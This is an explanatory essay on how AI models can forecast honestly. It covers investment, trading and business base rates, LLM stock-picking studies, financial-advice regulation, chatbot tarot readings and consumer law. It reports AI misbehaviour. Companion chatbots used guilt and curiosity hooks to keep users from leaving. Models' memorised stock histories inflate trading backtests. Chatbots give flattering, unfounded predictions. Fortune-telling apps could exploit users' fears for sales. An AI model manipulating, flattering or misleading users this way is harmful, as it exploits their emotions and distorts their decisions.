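### Will this investment pay?

Priya might mean making any profit, or doing better than an index fund, which holds all the shares in a market index and earns the market's return minus a small fee. The index fund is a good comparison because she could easily buy one instead.

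Professional fund managers are a reasonable reference class for people who choose shares, though probably a generous one for amateurs. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Among British funds holding large and medium-sized British companies, 89% did worse than their benchmark in 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Europe Year-End 2025*. Managers do better in some markets. Only 38% of emerging-market funds did worse than their index in the first half of 2026.

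S&P earns fees from funds that track its indexes, so it benefits when active managers look bad. But the research firm Morningstar, which covers 9,226 American funds (Morningstar, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports from Morningstar's data that 75% of active funds trailed passive ones over ten years. Among active funds that invest in large, fast-growing American companies, only 5% survived the decade and beat their passive benchmark.

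Choosing last year's winners isn't a reliable way to pick funds that will do well. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* reports that funds in the top half of the rankings stayed there over five years less often than they would have by chance.

These rates are only a rough guide to Priya's share, because a fund charges fees and spreads its money over many companies. But they show that full-time professionals usually fail to beat the index, so an assistant needs a very good reason to tell her she will.

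### The range for a fund and for a single share

Priya also needs to know how much she could lose. That depends on the average return and the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary from year to year. Suppose a broad share fund returns 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, and its yearly returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A return of zero is 6/16, or 0.375, standard deviations below the average. About 35% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the fund has about a 35% chance of losing money in a given year. In eight years out of ten, the return will be within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, or between −15% and +27%.

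Single shares vary much more. Suppose each share has the same 6% average but a standard deviation of 40%, and that the correlation between any two shares is 0.16, so they move together only slightly. An equal mix of n shares then has a standard deviation of

40% × √(0.16 + 0.84/n)

As n grows, one company's bad luck increasingly cancels out another's good luck, and the result approaches 16%. It can't fall further because a recession hurts nearly all companies at once.

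| Holding | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss in one year | Chance of losing over a quarter | Range for 8 years in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | 40% | 44% | 22% | −45% to +57% |
| 20 shares | 18% | 37% | 4% | −17% to +29% |
| Broad fund | 16% | 35% | 3% | −15% to +27% |

The average return is the same in every row. Priya takes on far more risk by buying one share, and she can't expect to earn more for it unless she knows something other investors don't.

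The normal distribution makes extreme losses look too rare. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost a third of its value in 23 trading days in early 2020. A year has about 252 trading days, so under the assumptions above, the standard deviation over 23 days is 16% × √(23/252), or about 4.8%. A fall of a third is seven standard deviations below the average, which should happen in about one 23-day period in a trillion. The fund's 18.6% loss in 2022, by contrast, fits the model well, since a year at least that bad should happen about once every 16 years.

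The bell curve also gives a single share a 0.4% chance of losing more than 100%, which is impossible for someone who has simply bought it. It doesn't account separately for bankruptcy, in which Priya would lose her whole investment. The 6% average return is also an assumption. If the true average is 4%, the fund's chance of losing money in a year is 40%.

### What a good story about a share is worth

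Priya replies that the company is about to sign a contract with a large carmaker, that its new factory will open next year and that its rivals are struggling. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to be true as a whole. If the three claims are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, about 34%.

Even if the story about the contract is true, Priya may not make money from it. If other investors already know about the contract, they will have pushed up the price, and she will profit only if the company does better than they expect. Wang found that for headlines that appeared in 2026, the price movement remaining after an hour was not measurably above zero.

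Most shares also have an attractive story, because people need a reason to buy them. Suppose, with invented figures, that enthusiasts could tell such a story about 90% of the shares that go on to beat the market and 85% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, so a good story would raise a 40% chance of beating the market to only 41%. An assistant can ask Priya whether she could have told an equally good story about a company whose shares then fell.

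An honest answer, using the assumed figures from the table, would be:

"I don't know whether this share will go up. Single shares often swing so much that you'd have a bit over a 40% chance of losing money in a year, and about a 20% chance of losing more than £5,000. In a broad fund, the chance of losing that much would be about 3%, or somewhat more in a crash. These are rough figures for a typical share, and I haven't studied this company's accounts. Will you need any of this money in the next few years?"

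If Priya still wants the share, the assistant can point out that she could invest only part of her money. If she puts in £2,000 and the company goes bankrupt, she will still have £18,000.

### Can I live by trading?

Day traders buy and sell within the same day, and exchanges can record every trader's results. In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed everyone who started day trading Brazilian share-index futures between 2013 and 2015 and kept going for at least 300 days. 97% of them lost money, and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller's $54 a day. The best trader averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. If those daily results were normally distributed, even this trader would have lost money on about 45% of days.

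The 97% covers only the 1,551 people who lasted more than 300 days, out of almost 20,000 who started, according to The Motley Fool's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019). The 0.4% is therefore about six people. Some who quit sooner may have made a quick profit, but they weren't making a living from trading. The researchers also found that the proportion of successful traders fell as the number of days traded rose, which is a poor sign for anyone hoping to improve with practice.

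Results from Taiwan are a little better. Fewer than 20% of 3,470 day traders on its futures exchange made a net profit in the year to September 2008, according to CXO Advisory. But a profit in one year can be luck. *The cross-section of speculator skill*, a study of Taiwanese share traders from 1992 to 2006, ranked traders by one year's returns and tracked their returns the following year. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day after fees in that second year, so a few traders have skill, but under 1% of day traders could reliably make money after fees.

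An assistant should therefore start with an estimate of less than 1 in 100 that a user who plans to leave her job and trade will succeed. The Taiwanese results suggest that a full year of unusually high profits, after fees and with real money, should raise that estimate. A good month shouldn't raise it much, and neither should success with a practice account, which usually leaves out some costs and the fear of losing real money.

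### Will my business survive?

In the United States, 51.6% of the private businesses that started in March 2019 were still operating in March 2024, according to Sherwood News (2025). Of those that started in 2013, 34.7% were still operating ten years later (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). A business that has lasted five years therefore has about a 67% chance of lasting another five (34.7 ÷ 51.6). This estimate is approximate because the two groups started in different years.

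Five-year survival rates for new businesses vary by state, from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia (Axios, *Indiana startups survive longer than average*, 2025). If a user is about to sign a five-year lease for a bakery in Seattle, the assistant can tell her that nearly 6 in 10 new businesses in Washington close within five years, and suggest that she negotiate the right to leave early.

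*The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that these figures count establishments, usually single places of business, and that a company may own several. A new branch of a supermarket chain presumably has better prospects than a first-time owner's bakery. The data come from employment records, so they largely leave out people who work alone. Survival also isn't the same as success, because some owners close a profitable shop to retire and others keep an unprofitable one open for years.

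### Will I have enough to retire?

Whether a user has saved enough money depends on what they plan to spend, so there is no simple base rate. An assistant has to project their savings forward and give a range.

Anita is 47 and has £100,000 in a broad share fund. She wants £250,000 at 67, in addition to her state pension, and won't be adding any money. A simple calculator that grows her savings by 6% every year shows £321,000, well above her target. But returns vary from year to year, and losses reduce compound growth more than equal percentage gains increase it. For example, a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss would leave her with 96% of what she started with.

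If each year's return has an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 16%, and doesn't depend on the year before, Anita's median result after 20 years is about £255,000. She has an 80% chance of having between roughly £105,000 and £610,000. The £321,000 is the average of all possible results. A few very large results pull it up, so she has a better than 60% chance of ending up with less. Her chance of reaching £250,000 is about even, and waiting until she is 70 raises it to nearly 60%.

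The assistant should also ask whether the £250,000 is in today's money. If prices rise by 2% a year, £250,000 in 20 years will buy about as much as £168,000 buys now.

Anita has more control over the result of her savings plan than Priya has over her share. She can save more, retire later or spend less, and the assistant can show how each choice changes the odds.

### Language models as stock pickers

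To test whether language models can choose shares, Wang had six of them trade shares in 56 large American companies. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the most powerful models available. Each traded in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. After every five trading days, it received prices, market indicators and recent headlines, and decided what to buy or sell.

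In 91 runs, no model had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after accounting for movements in the market and in broad types of share. In the median run, those movements explained 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same industry on the same day. The models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. The models favoured companies with good news, but two of them earned just as much when they traded without headlines. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one impressive run is weak evidence of skill.

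Wang's results don't prove that the models have no skill, because a year of returns is a small sample. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested models in live markets and found that they could beat the market, but not reliably when they worked alone. When finding data, doing arithmetic and interpreting accounts, they made errors that an ordinary investor might not notice.

Older results often look better because the models had already seen the answers. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, before its training data ended. It got the direction right 75% of the time, possibly from memory, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the true ranking was 0.69, but fell to 0.25, which could be chance, for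 periods after its training data ended.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) notes that most tests of AI trading programs cover short historical periods and don't control for such memories. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, FINSABER, in which much of the models' apparent advantage disappeared once researchers kept the models from using future information and included companies that had failed.

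A test of a trading strategy can also use future news by accident. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a company's shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test treated each headline as available from the start of its calendar date, because it could then trade at a closing price set before the headline came out. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade. An assistant that quotes a trading program's past returns should first check that the test period came after the model's training and that the program used only information that was public at the time.

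### Language models as financial planners

Models give much better advice about ordinary saving. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with spending and investing. They put these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice throughout their lives, including through job losses and market falls.

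The advice would have moved most people closer to what economists recommend. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly everyone invested in shares, mainly through diversified funds. The model was weaker on details. It relied on round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, so retired people spent too little of their savings. It also told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they could afford not to.

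The advice also depended on the user's gender. When the researchers used only requests written by men, average wealth at 60 was around 5% higher than with requests written by women, because the model recommended putting more into shares. About two thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical requests. A developer can test an assistant by adding the same statements to identical requests. The study can't show whether real people would follow the advice, especially after a market crash.

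### Where information becomes regulated advice

In the United Kingdom, regulated financial advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to give it. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without recommending one to a particular person. For example, "A broad fund protects you if one company fails" is guidance, while "With £20,000 and no debts, you should buy this fund" looks like advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) explains that a recent reform also lets authorised firms offer "targeted support", which recommends something to a group of similar customers.

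A general-purpose chatbot can produce the second sentence about Priya's £20,000 as easily as the first, but the FCA doesn't regulate such chatbots. The FCA says a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit (FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*). In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), the lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice.

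In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if the advice turned out badly. Mills, who carried out a review for the FCA, recommended that it examine within six months how people use general-purpose chatbots for money matters and whether the regulatory boundary should move. But a strict rule could take away the only financial help some people get, since only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice.

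In October the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). Days later, another senior official said the regulator would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The experiments on agreeable chatbots suggest that reminding users that a reply comes from an AI may achieve little, but telling Priya "You won't get compensation if this goes wrong" at least gives her a fact she can use.

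American and European law both distinguish personal investment advice from general advice. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others about securities for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't cover publishers of genuine newsletters whose advice isn't tailored to individual subscribers. The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about buying, selling or holding a financial product. Under either law, a chatbot that asks about a user's savings, age and debts before it names a share resembles an adviser more than a newsletter.

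## Requests for horoscopes and tarot, and the risk of exploiting users

Some users want fortune-telling rather than a forecast. For example, Nadia has a job interview on Thursday and asks an assistant to read her tarot cards. A tarot deck has 78 picture cards with traditional meanings, and a reader draws a few and relates them to the client's question. The cards contain no information about Nadia's interview, so a reading could deceive her, depending on what the assistant claims and what she thinks it is claiming.

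### Explaining, playing and predicting

If Nadia asks what the Tower card means, the assistant can answer that tarot readers associate it with sudden upheaval. This is true, and it doesn't imply that tarot works. The assistant can also get a card's traditional meaning wrong. Most readers take the Death card to mean an ending or a change, so telling Nadia that it foretells a death would misinform her. Horoscopes also involve calculation. One person interviewed by Ling and colleagues complained that ChatGPT couldn't accurately work out complex charts in BaZi, a Chinese system based on the date and hour of birth.

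Nadia may instead ask the assistant to play a fortune-teller. It can then announce in a theatrical voice that the Tower foretells upheaval at her interview, and this won't mislead her if she knows it is a performance. It still shouldn't claim to have shuffled a deck, because a language model asked to draw a card just writes the name of one, and the conversation so far may influence which one. The assistant should use a random number generator, let Nadia draw her own card, or tell her that it is choosing one.

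If an assistant tells a user "You drew the Sun, so you'll get the job" and presents this prediction as true, it is claiming knowledge it doesn't have, even if the user does get the job.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Askell and Carlsmith use tarot as an example in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Claude can explain a card's meaning without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. The user can still ask Claude what it thinks of tarot. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to take more care where a practice could do harm, as with alternative medicine. They also distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know don't express the speaker's own view. Role-play at a user's request is performative, so Claude can play a fortune-teller without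 lying.

A reading is only a game if both the user and the assistant know it is one. Many people who post about DeepSeek's readings believe them, so an assistant can't assume that someone who asks for a reading thinks of it as a game. It can remove most of the doubt by saying at the start, "Happy to. I'll read them the way a tarot reader would, though I don't think cards can predict what happens on Thursday." Saying this once is enough, because a disclaimer after every card would spoil the game and tell the user nothing new.

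When Claude speaks for itself, it must meet a stricter standard of honesty than most people live by. Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies, along with false impressions created by selective emphasis or technically true statements. They want Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. They also count deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as dishonest, and they forbid persuasion that exploits psychological biases. An assistant that knowingly used Barnum statements to convince Nadia would break these last two rules.

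OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, included an example close to fortune-telling in its version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. OpenAI classed "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie that goes too far. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't predict her response and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust. In another example, a user asks for made-up statistics for a satirical article, and OpenAI didn't count this as lying because the user doesn't expect the truth. The same reasoning would permit a reading that the user treats as a game. The Model Spec also allowed the model to explain that a practice has no evidence behind it, but not to condemn the practice wholesale.

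In that version, OpenAI told the model to express uncertainty in ordinary words by default and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. This default fits badly with honest forecasting. An assistant that followed it would tell Nadia only that she "might" get the job, even though she was presumably asking for a number when she said "What are my chances?"

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and supporting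 human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

The older examples are probably still a fair guide, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz quotes a new passage that warns models against aiming for immediate approval, which fails people when they most need the model's judgement, and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which takes the choice away from them. The assistant therefore shouldn't give Nadia a glowing reading just because she would enjoy one, but it also shouldn't decide that she really needs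 a lecture on evidence. A tarot reading for someone who may believe in it is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with such cases.

### When to stop playing

Nadia can end the game whenever she likes, and sometimes the assistant should end it without waiting for her.

If a user who requested a tarot reading about an interview asks, "Do you actually believe this?", the assistant should answer as itself: "No. I don't think the cards can predict how your interview will go, but they can help you notice what you're worried about." If she asks about astrology, it can describe a test that the physicist Shawn Carlson published in *Nature* in 1985. Astrologers received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of them that person's. They expected to pick the right profile at least half the time, but did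 so only about a third of the time, as they would have by guessing.

The assistant should also stop playing along when a user bases a serious decision on a reading. Suppose Nadia likes her reading and writes that she'll resign tomorrow because she drew cards that signify a new start. The assistant could reply, "I'd like to pause the reading for a moment. Tarot can't predict whether you'll get this job. Could you wait to resign until you have an offer in writing?"

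People told Ling and colleagues that a fortune-teller with professional ethics might decline to discuss matters of life and death, and that some older ones won't read for anyone under 20. One interviewee imagined a parent asking a chatbot whether to let a surgeon operate on their child and how likely the operation was to succeed. She thought a human fortune-teller would refuse to answer, while a chatbot might offer comfort without knowing anything. The success rate is a medical fact that the surgeon can probably supply, so an assistant should refuse to consult the cards but still help the parent prepare questions for the surgeon.

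If Nadia writes that she hasn't slept since she drew the Tower, keeping up the theatrical voice would be cruel. The assistant should drop it, tell her plainly that the card is not a sign that something bad will happen, and ask what is keeping her awake. If she mentions harming herself, or believes the cards are giving her orders, the assistant should stop the reading and help her reach someone who can look after her.

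Ling and colleagues suggest that fortune-telling systems watch for anxious wording, such as repeated use of "scared" or "fail", and respond by switching from a cryptic oracle to a supportive guide. They compare this to cold reading. The comparison is apt, and it also points to a risk, because an app that can detect fear can use it to choose the best moment to sell the user something.

### Whether readings do more good than harm

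Refusing every reading would avoid these difficulties, but it would be condescending to the many people who know what they are asking for. Askell and Carlsmith list lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, and refusing to engage with fiction, among the faults of an overcautious assistant. A refusal may also be no more informative than a reading. In one of the online communities that Ling and colleagues followed, a user asked why ChatGPT had declined to tell a fortune and had offered "believe in yourself" advice instead. That advice, like a horoscope, would suit anyone. A user who gets such a reply can also quickly find a less scrupulous app.

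A reading can be useful without predicting anything. If the Tower card immediately makes Nadia think of a gap in her CV, she has found something to prepare for, although a random photograph might have worked just as well. Readings can also comfort people who don't believe them, like the student who found DeepSeek's readings calming before her entrance exam.

Some predictions, such as "He will come back," comfort only a user who thinks they might be true, and she may then act on them. One woman told Ling and colleagues that the overall score in her reading could set her mood for the day, and another said she thinks twice about things her reading discourages. A third interviewee returns to the chatbot to reconfirm a decision whenever doubts arise. But doubts can be worth examining, and a chatbot that removes them could lead someone to sign a bad lease.

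The assistant can decide whether something belongs in a reading by asking whether it would still help a user who knew that the card had come up by chance. The question "What would you do if the interview went badly?" would still help Nadia, but the prediction "The interview will go well" would not, so the assistant should leave the prediction out unless she is clearly treating the whole reading as a joke. Ling and colleagues argue instead that a fortune-telling system should be judged by how well it meets users' psychological needs, not by its accuracy. That standard is reasonable for a game, but it would also mean that the best chatbot for the business owner who has his fortune retold until he is happy is one that tells him what he wants to hear the first time.

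### How fortune-telling becomes expensive

A single reading costs little, so a fraudulent fortune-teller earns most from clients who keep coming back. The fortune-teller may charge a small fee to find out what a client is worried about, then blame a curse and offer to lift it. The client can't test this claim. If she pays and nothing bad happens, the ritual seems to have worked, and if something bad does happen, the fortune-teller can say the curse was stronger than it first appeared. The fortune-teller may also warn her to keep the ritual secret, which prevents her family from objecting.

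Rising fees make it harder to stop. Suppose the first visit costs £10 and the price doubles each time. Each new fee is then £10 more than everything the client has paid before. The fortune-teller can always tell her that one more payment will keep the earlier money from going to waste. After ten visits she will have paid £10,230. Real losses can be far larger. The American novelist Jude Deveraux lost about $17 million to Rose Marks, a fortune-teller in Florida whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2013.

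Patrice Runner, a Canadian, ran a scheme that mailed Americans letters from supposed psychics. The letters looked personal but were mass-produced, like the identical personality profiles that Forer gave his students, and anyone who paid once received dozens more. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme took more than $175 million from over 1.3 million people, and a judge sentenced Runner to ten years in prison in 2024. A fraudster could now use a language model to write each victim a different letter that mentions the divorce or illness she described.

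### Apps that read fortunes

Fortune-telling apps were popular before chatbots, and many now use a language model to give readings. Most of the people Ling and colleagues interviewed used either ChatGPT or Cece, a Chinese app for astrology, tarot and BaZi. Others had tried specialised services such as Quin and FateTell. Cece also has a forum and matches users whose charts are supposedly compatible. Interviewees liked the low price, the convenience and not having a human there who might judge them. One turned to Cece late at night when she was anxious.

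A general chatbot will read cards for free, so a specialised app probably can't charge much for a reading alone. It has to sell extra detail, a subscription or more frequent readings, and each gives the developer a reason to leave the user slightly worried or curious. The table shows how an app could copy the methods of a dishonest fortune-teller.

| Dishonest fortune-teller | App or chatbot |
|---|---|
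| Discovers what the client fears | Stores the worries a user has typed and brings them up again |
| Warns of a curse | Sends a notification about "a dangerous week for your sign" |
| Charges more for a stronger remedy | Blurs the most important paragraph until the user pays |
| Arranges the next visit | Ends each reading by hinting at what the next card will reveal |
| Keeps the client away from her family | Tells the user that it understands her better than her friends do |

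A developer could end up with these features without planning to exploit anyone. If it tests several endings for a reading and keeps the one that leads to the most purchases, it may well choose the one that frightens people most. Prices can also look smaller than they are. A hypothetical subscription of £7.99 a week costs about £415 a year.

Ling and colleagues propose showing a ten-second animation of blinking stars before each reading, to create a solemn mood and help users suspend disbelief. They also suggest a persona modelled on a traditional elder. Both features would be harmless in a game, but they would make a reading more convincing without making it more accurate, which is a reason to keep them out of an app that charges for the next reading. Ling and colleagues' proposal to let users switch between a "rational" and a "spiritual" mode is better, because users choose how the reading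 is framed.

Many such apps run on models from large AI companies, so those companies' rules matter too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets a business that builds on Claude give it a persona, but not make it manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency, exploited emotions or threats. Claude should also refuse to help a business break consumer protection law, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A business could therefore have Claude play a fortune-teller called "Madame Zora", but couldn't have it tell Nadia that her luck will run out at midnight unless she upgrades.

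OpenAI's 2025 rules gave developers more freedom. The rule against lying was a default that developers could explicitly override, although OpenAI added that using a model to mislead people might break its usage policies. Developers could not override the rule against relationships that undermine a user's desire for human company. That rule would prohibit what the last row of the table describes, but it would not clearly prohibit the others.

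### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence on such tactics comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or implied that the chatbot would suffer alone. Others hinted at something interesting, such as a photo the user hadn't seen yet. One of the six apps, which focused on wellbeing, never sent such messages, so developers can avoid them.

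The researchers then tested these messages in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. People normally write almost nothing after a goodbye, so this may amount to only a few extra messages. More troubling, people stayed out of curiosity or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. A developer who measured only the length of conversations would have counted these longer ones as a success, even when users were annoyed.

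None of the six apps told fortunes, so fortune-telling apps may use these tactics more or less often. But "Before you go, there's one more card you should see" is the same kind of message as the one about the unseen photo. It may work better, because the card is supposed to be about the user's own future.

### Asking again until the answer is right

Users can also keep coming back without any prompting from the tool. Two of the women Ling and colleagues interviewed described much the same habit as the business owner: one recalculates her reading if it seems slightly off, and the other repeats a question until the answer feels right. Many users change the wording a little each time, so each repeat feels like a new question. This evidence comes from a small group of mostly young, educated people, only six of whom used such tools every week, so it shows that the habit exists but not how common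 it is.

Some participants in the same study praised AI for being objective. One thought its readings were more genuine than a human's because his own expectations didn't influence them. But if a user keeps only the readings he likes, his expectations still determine the result, even if each reading is neutral.

Even a fortune-teller with some real ability would give users almost no information if they kept asking until they got a favourable reading. Suppose a chatbot gave a favourable reading to 70% of people who were going to get a job and to 50% of those who weren't. A single favourable reading would have a likelihood ratio of 70/50, or 1.4, and would raise a 20% chance to about 26%. Now suppose every user asks up to five times and stops at the first favourable reading. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, for people who will get the job, and 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, for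 those who won't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.03, and the 20% chance rises only to about 20.5%. Real tarot readings have a likelihood ratio of 1, however many times the user asks.

Ling and colleagues suggest that when a reading disappoints a user, the chatbot ask how it relates to her worries and what she could do to change the outcome. This is better than another draw, provided the assistant doesn't treat the reading as a real forecast of something she now has to prevent.

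### What consumer law forbids

Courts and regulators can apply American and British consumer law to fortune-tellers without deciding whether anyone can see the future, because both countries' laws focus on how a business sells its services.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices, such as whether to pay. The Federal Trade Commission applied this rule to the companies behind Miss Cleo, a television psychic. It alleged that they had advertised free readings, charged callers anyway and demanded money that people didn't owe, but it didn't argue about her powers. In 2002 the companies agreed to pay $5 million and cancel an estimated $500 million in charges.

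An app that advertises "95% accurate readings" makes a factual claim, so it needs evidence, even if the readings come from AI. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they check for harm.

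Some states go further. New York makes it a crime to charge for telling fortunes or lifting curses, except in a show purely for entertainment. But the right to free speech limits such bans. In *Nefedro v. Montgomery County* (2010), Maryland's highest court struck down a county's ban on paid fortune-telling, though it noted that the county could still use fraud laws against dishonest fortune-tellers.

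The United Kingdom's Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951 required prosecutors to prove that a medium intended to deceive. General rules on unfair trading replaced it in 2008, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since replaced those rules. The 2024 Act bans misleading claims and aggressive selling that are likely to change an average customer's decision. If a practice is likely to affect a vulnerable group in particular, the test is how it would affect an average member of that group, and credulity counts as a source of vulnerability. A business that sells curse removal to frightened people therefore can't defend itself by arguing that most customers would not have believed its claims.

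The British Act also lists practices that are always unfair. A business can't exaggerate the danger to the personal security of a customer or her family if she doesn't buy. It also can't claim that its product helps people win games of chance, which might cover paid advice on lucky moments for prize draws. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

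A label such as "for entertainment only" is honest when the rest of the service matches it. It is unlikely to protect an app that tells a user she will fall ill and then offers her protection for £30. Consumer law does little for someone who gets a comforting but false prediction from a free, general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot isn't trying to sell her anything. Her protection then depends on how the developer has trained it.

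### Rules for an assistant

An assistant can give readings without exploiting anyone if it follows a few rules.

- Agree on the frame at the start. The assistant says once that it doesn't think the cards can predict events, and answers truthfully whenever the user asks.
- Invent no threats. It can explain that tarot readers associate the Tower with upheaval, but it never warns of a curse, an illness, a betrayal or a closing window of luck.
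- Leave no hook for the next reading. It doesn't hint at a hidden card or object when the user wants to leave.
- Give no new answer to the same question without new facts. If Nadia wants another card, the assistant can draw one for fun, but it tells her that the second card knows as little about Thursday as the first did.
- Keep payment away from fear. An app that charges shows the full price before the reading begins, and doesn't try to sell anything to a user who is upset.

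Under these rules, Nadia's reading might go like this:

"You've drawn the Tower, which tarot readers connect with sudden change. We can't tell from it how Thursday will go. Is there a question you're dreading from the interviewer? If so, we could practise your answer now. Otherwise, that's the whole reading, and good luck."

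## Testing an answer and an assistant

Rules such as those for Nadia's reading do little good unless someone checks that an assistant follows them. A user can check a single answer in a few minutes by asking four questions about each line. A developer needs many users and some arithmetic to find out whether an assistant's answers are generally personal, accurate and free of flattery.

### Four checks for one answer

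Owen, a school librarian, sent his first novel to 12 literary agents in September. By November two have turned it down, and he asks a chatbot, "Will I get an agent?" It replies:

"You notice things that other people miss. Two agents have said no, but ten still have your book. Working in a library has taught you patience. The right door will open when you're ready. An agent will ask to read the whole novel by 31 March."

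Owen can ask these questions about each line:

1. Could it turn out false, and by when?
2. Would most people accept it?
3. Would the opposite sound equally wise?
4. Which of my facts supports it?

| Line | Could it turn out false? | Would most people accept it? | Would the opposite sound as wise? | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You notice things…" | No | Yes | Yes: "You see the whole where others get lost in detail." | None |
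| "Two agents have said no…" | Yes, and Owen can check today | No | No | The numbers he gave |
| "Working in a library…" | Hardly | Most librarians would | Yes: "Other people's books have made you impatient to finish your own." | His job, but he never mentioned patience |
| "The right door will open…" | No | Yes | Yes: "No door opens until you push it." | None |
| "An agent will ask…" | Yes, on 31 March | No | No | None |

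Owen can ignore the first, third and fourth lines. The second is true but only repeats what he typed. The last line passes three checks but fails the fourth, because the chatbot has no grounds for it. That line would impress someone who checked only for vagueness, because it gives an outcome and a date. An honest forecast would start from how often agents ask to read all of a first novel.

Hyman's palm readings failed the third check, and one client called a reversed reading the most accurate she had ever had, according to the website Astrology and Science.

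The second check relies on a guess about other people. A developer can replace that guess with a measurement.

### The swap test

In a swap test, users try to pick their own reading from a set.

1. Have the assistant write readings for 100 users who asked about similar things.
2. Remove names, places and any other facts the users supplied. If Maya picks a reading because it mentions Leeds, she has only recognised her own message.
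3. Give each user five readings in random order, her own and four that the assistant wrote for other people. Neither she nor the person running the test should know which is hers.
4. Ask her which fits best, and count the correct picks.

If the readings contain nothing personal, each user has a 1 in 5 chance of picking her own, so 100 users would make 20 correct picks on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. A result of 23 could easily come from guessing, but guessing would produce 28 or more, at least two standard deviations above the average, only about 3 times in 100.

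A test of this size can miss a small effect. If users could recognise their own reading 30% of the time, about three tests in ten would still produce fewer than 28 correct picks. With 400 users, chance would give an average of 80 correct picks, with a standard deviation of 8. A true rate of 30% would give about 120, which is five standard deviations above chance.

### Tests of astrologers

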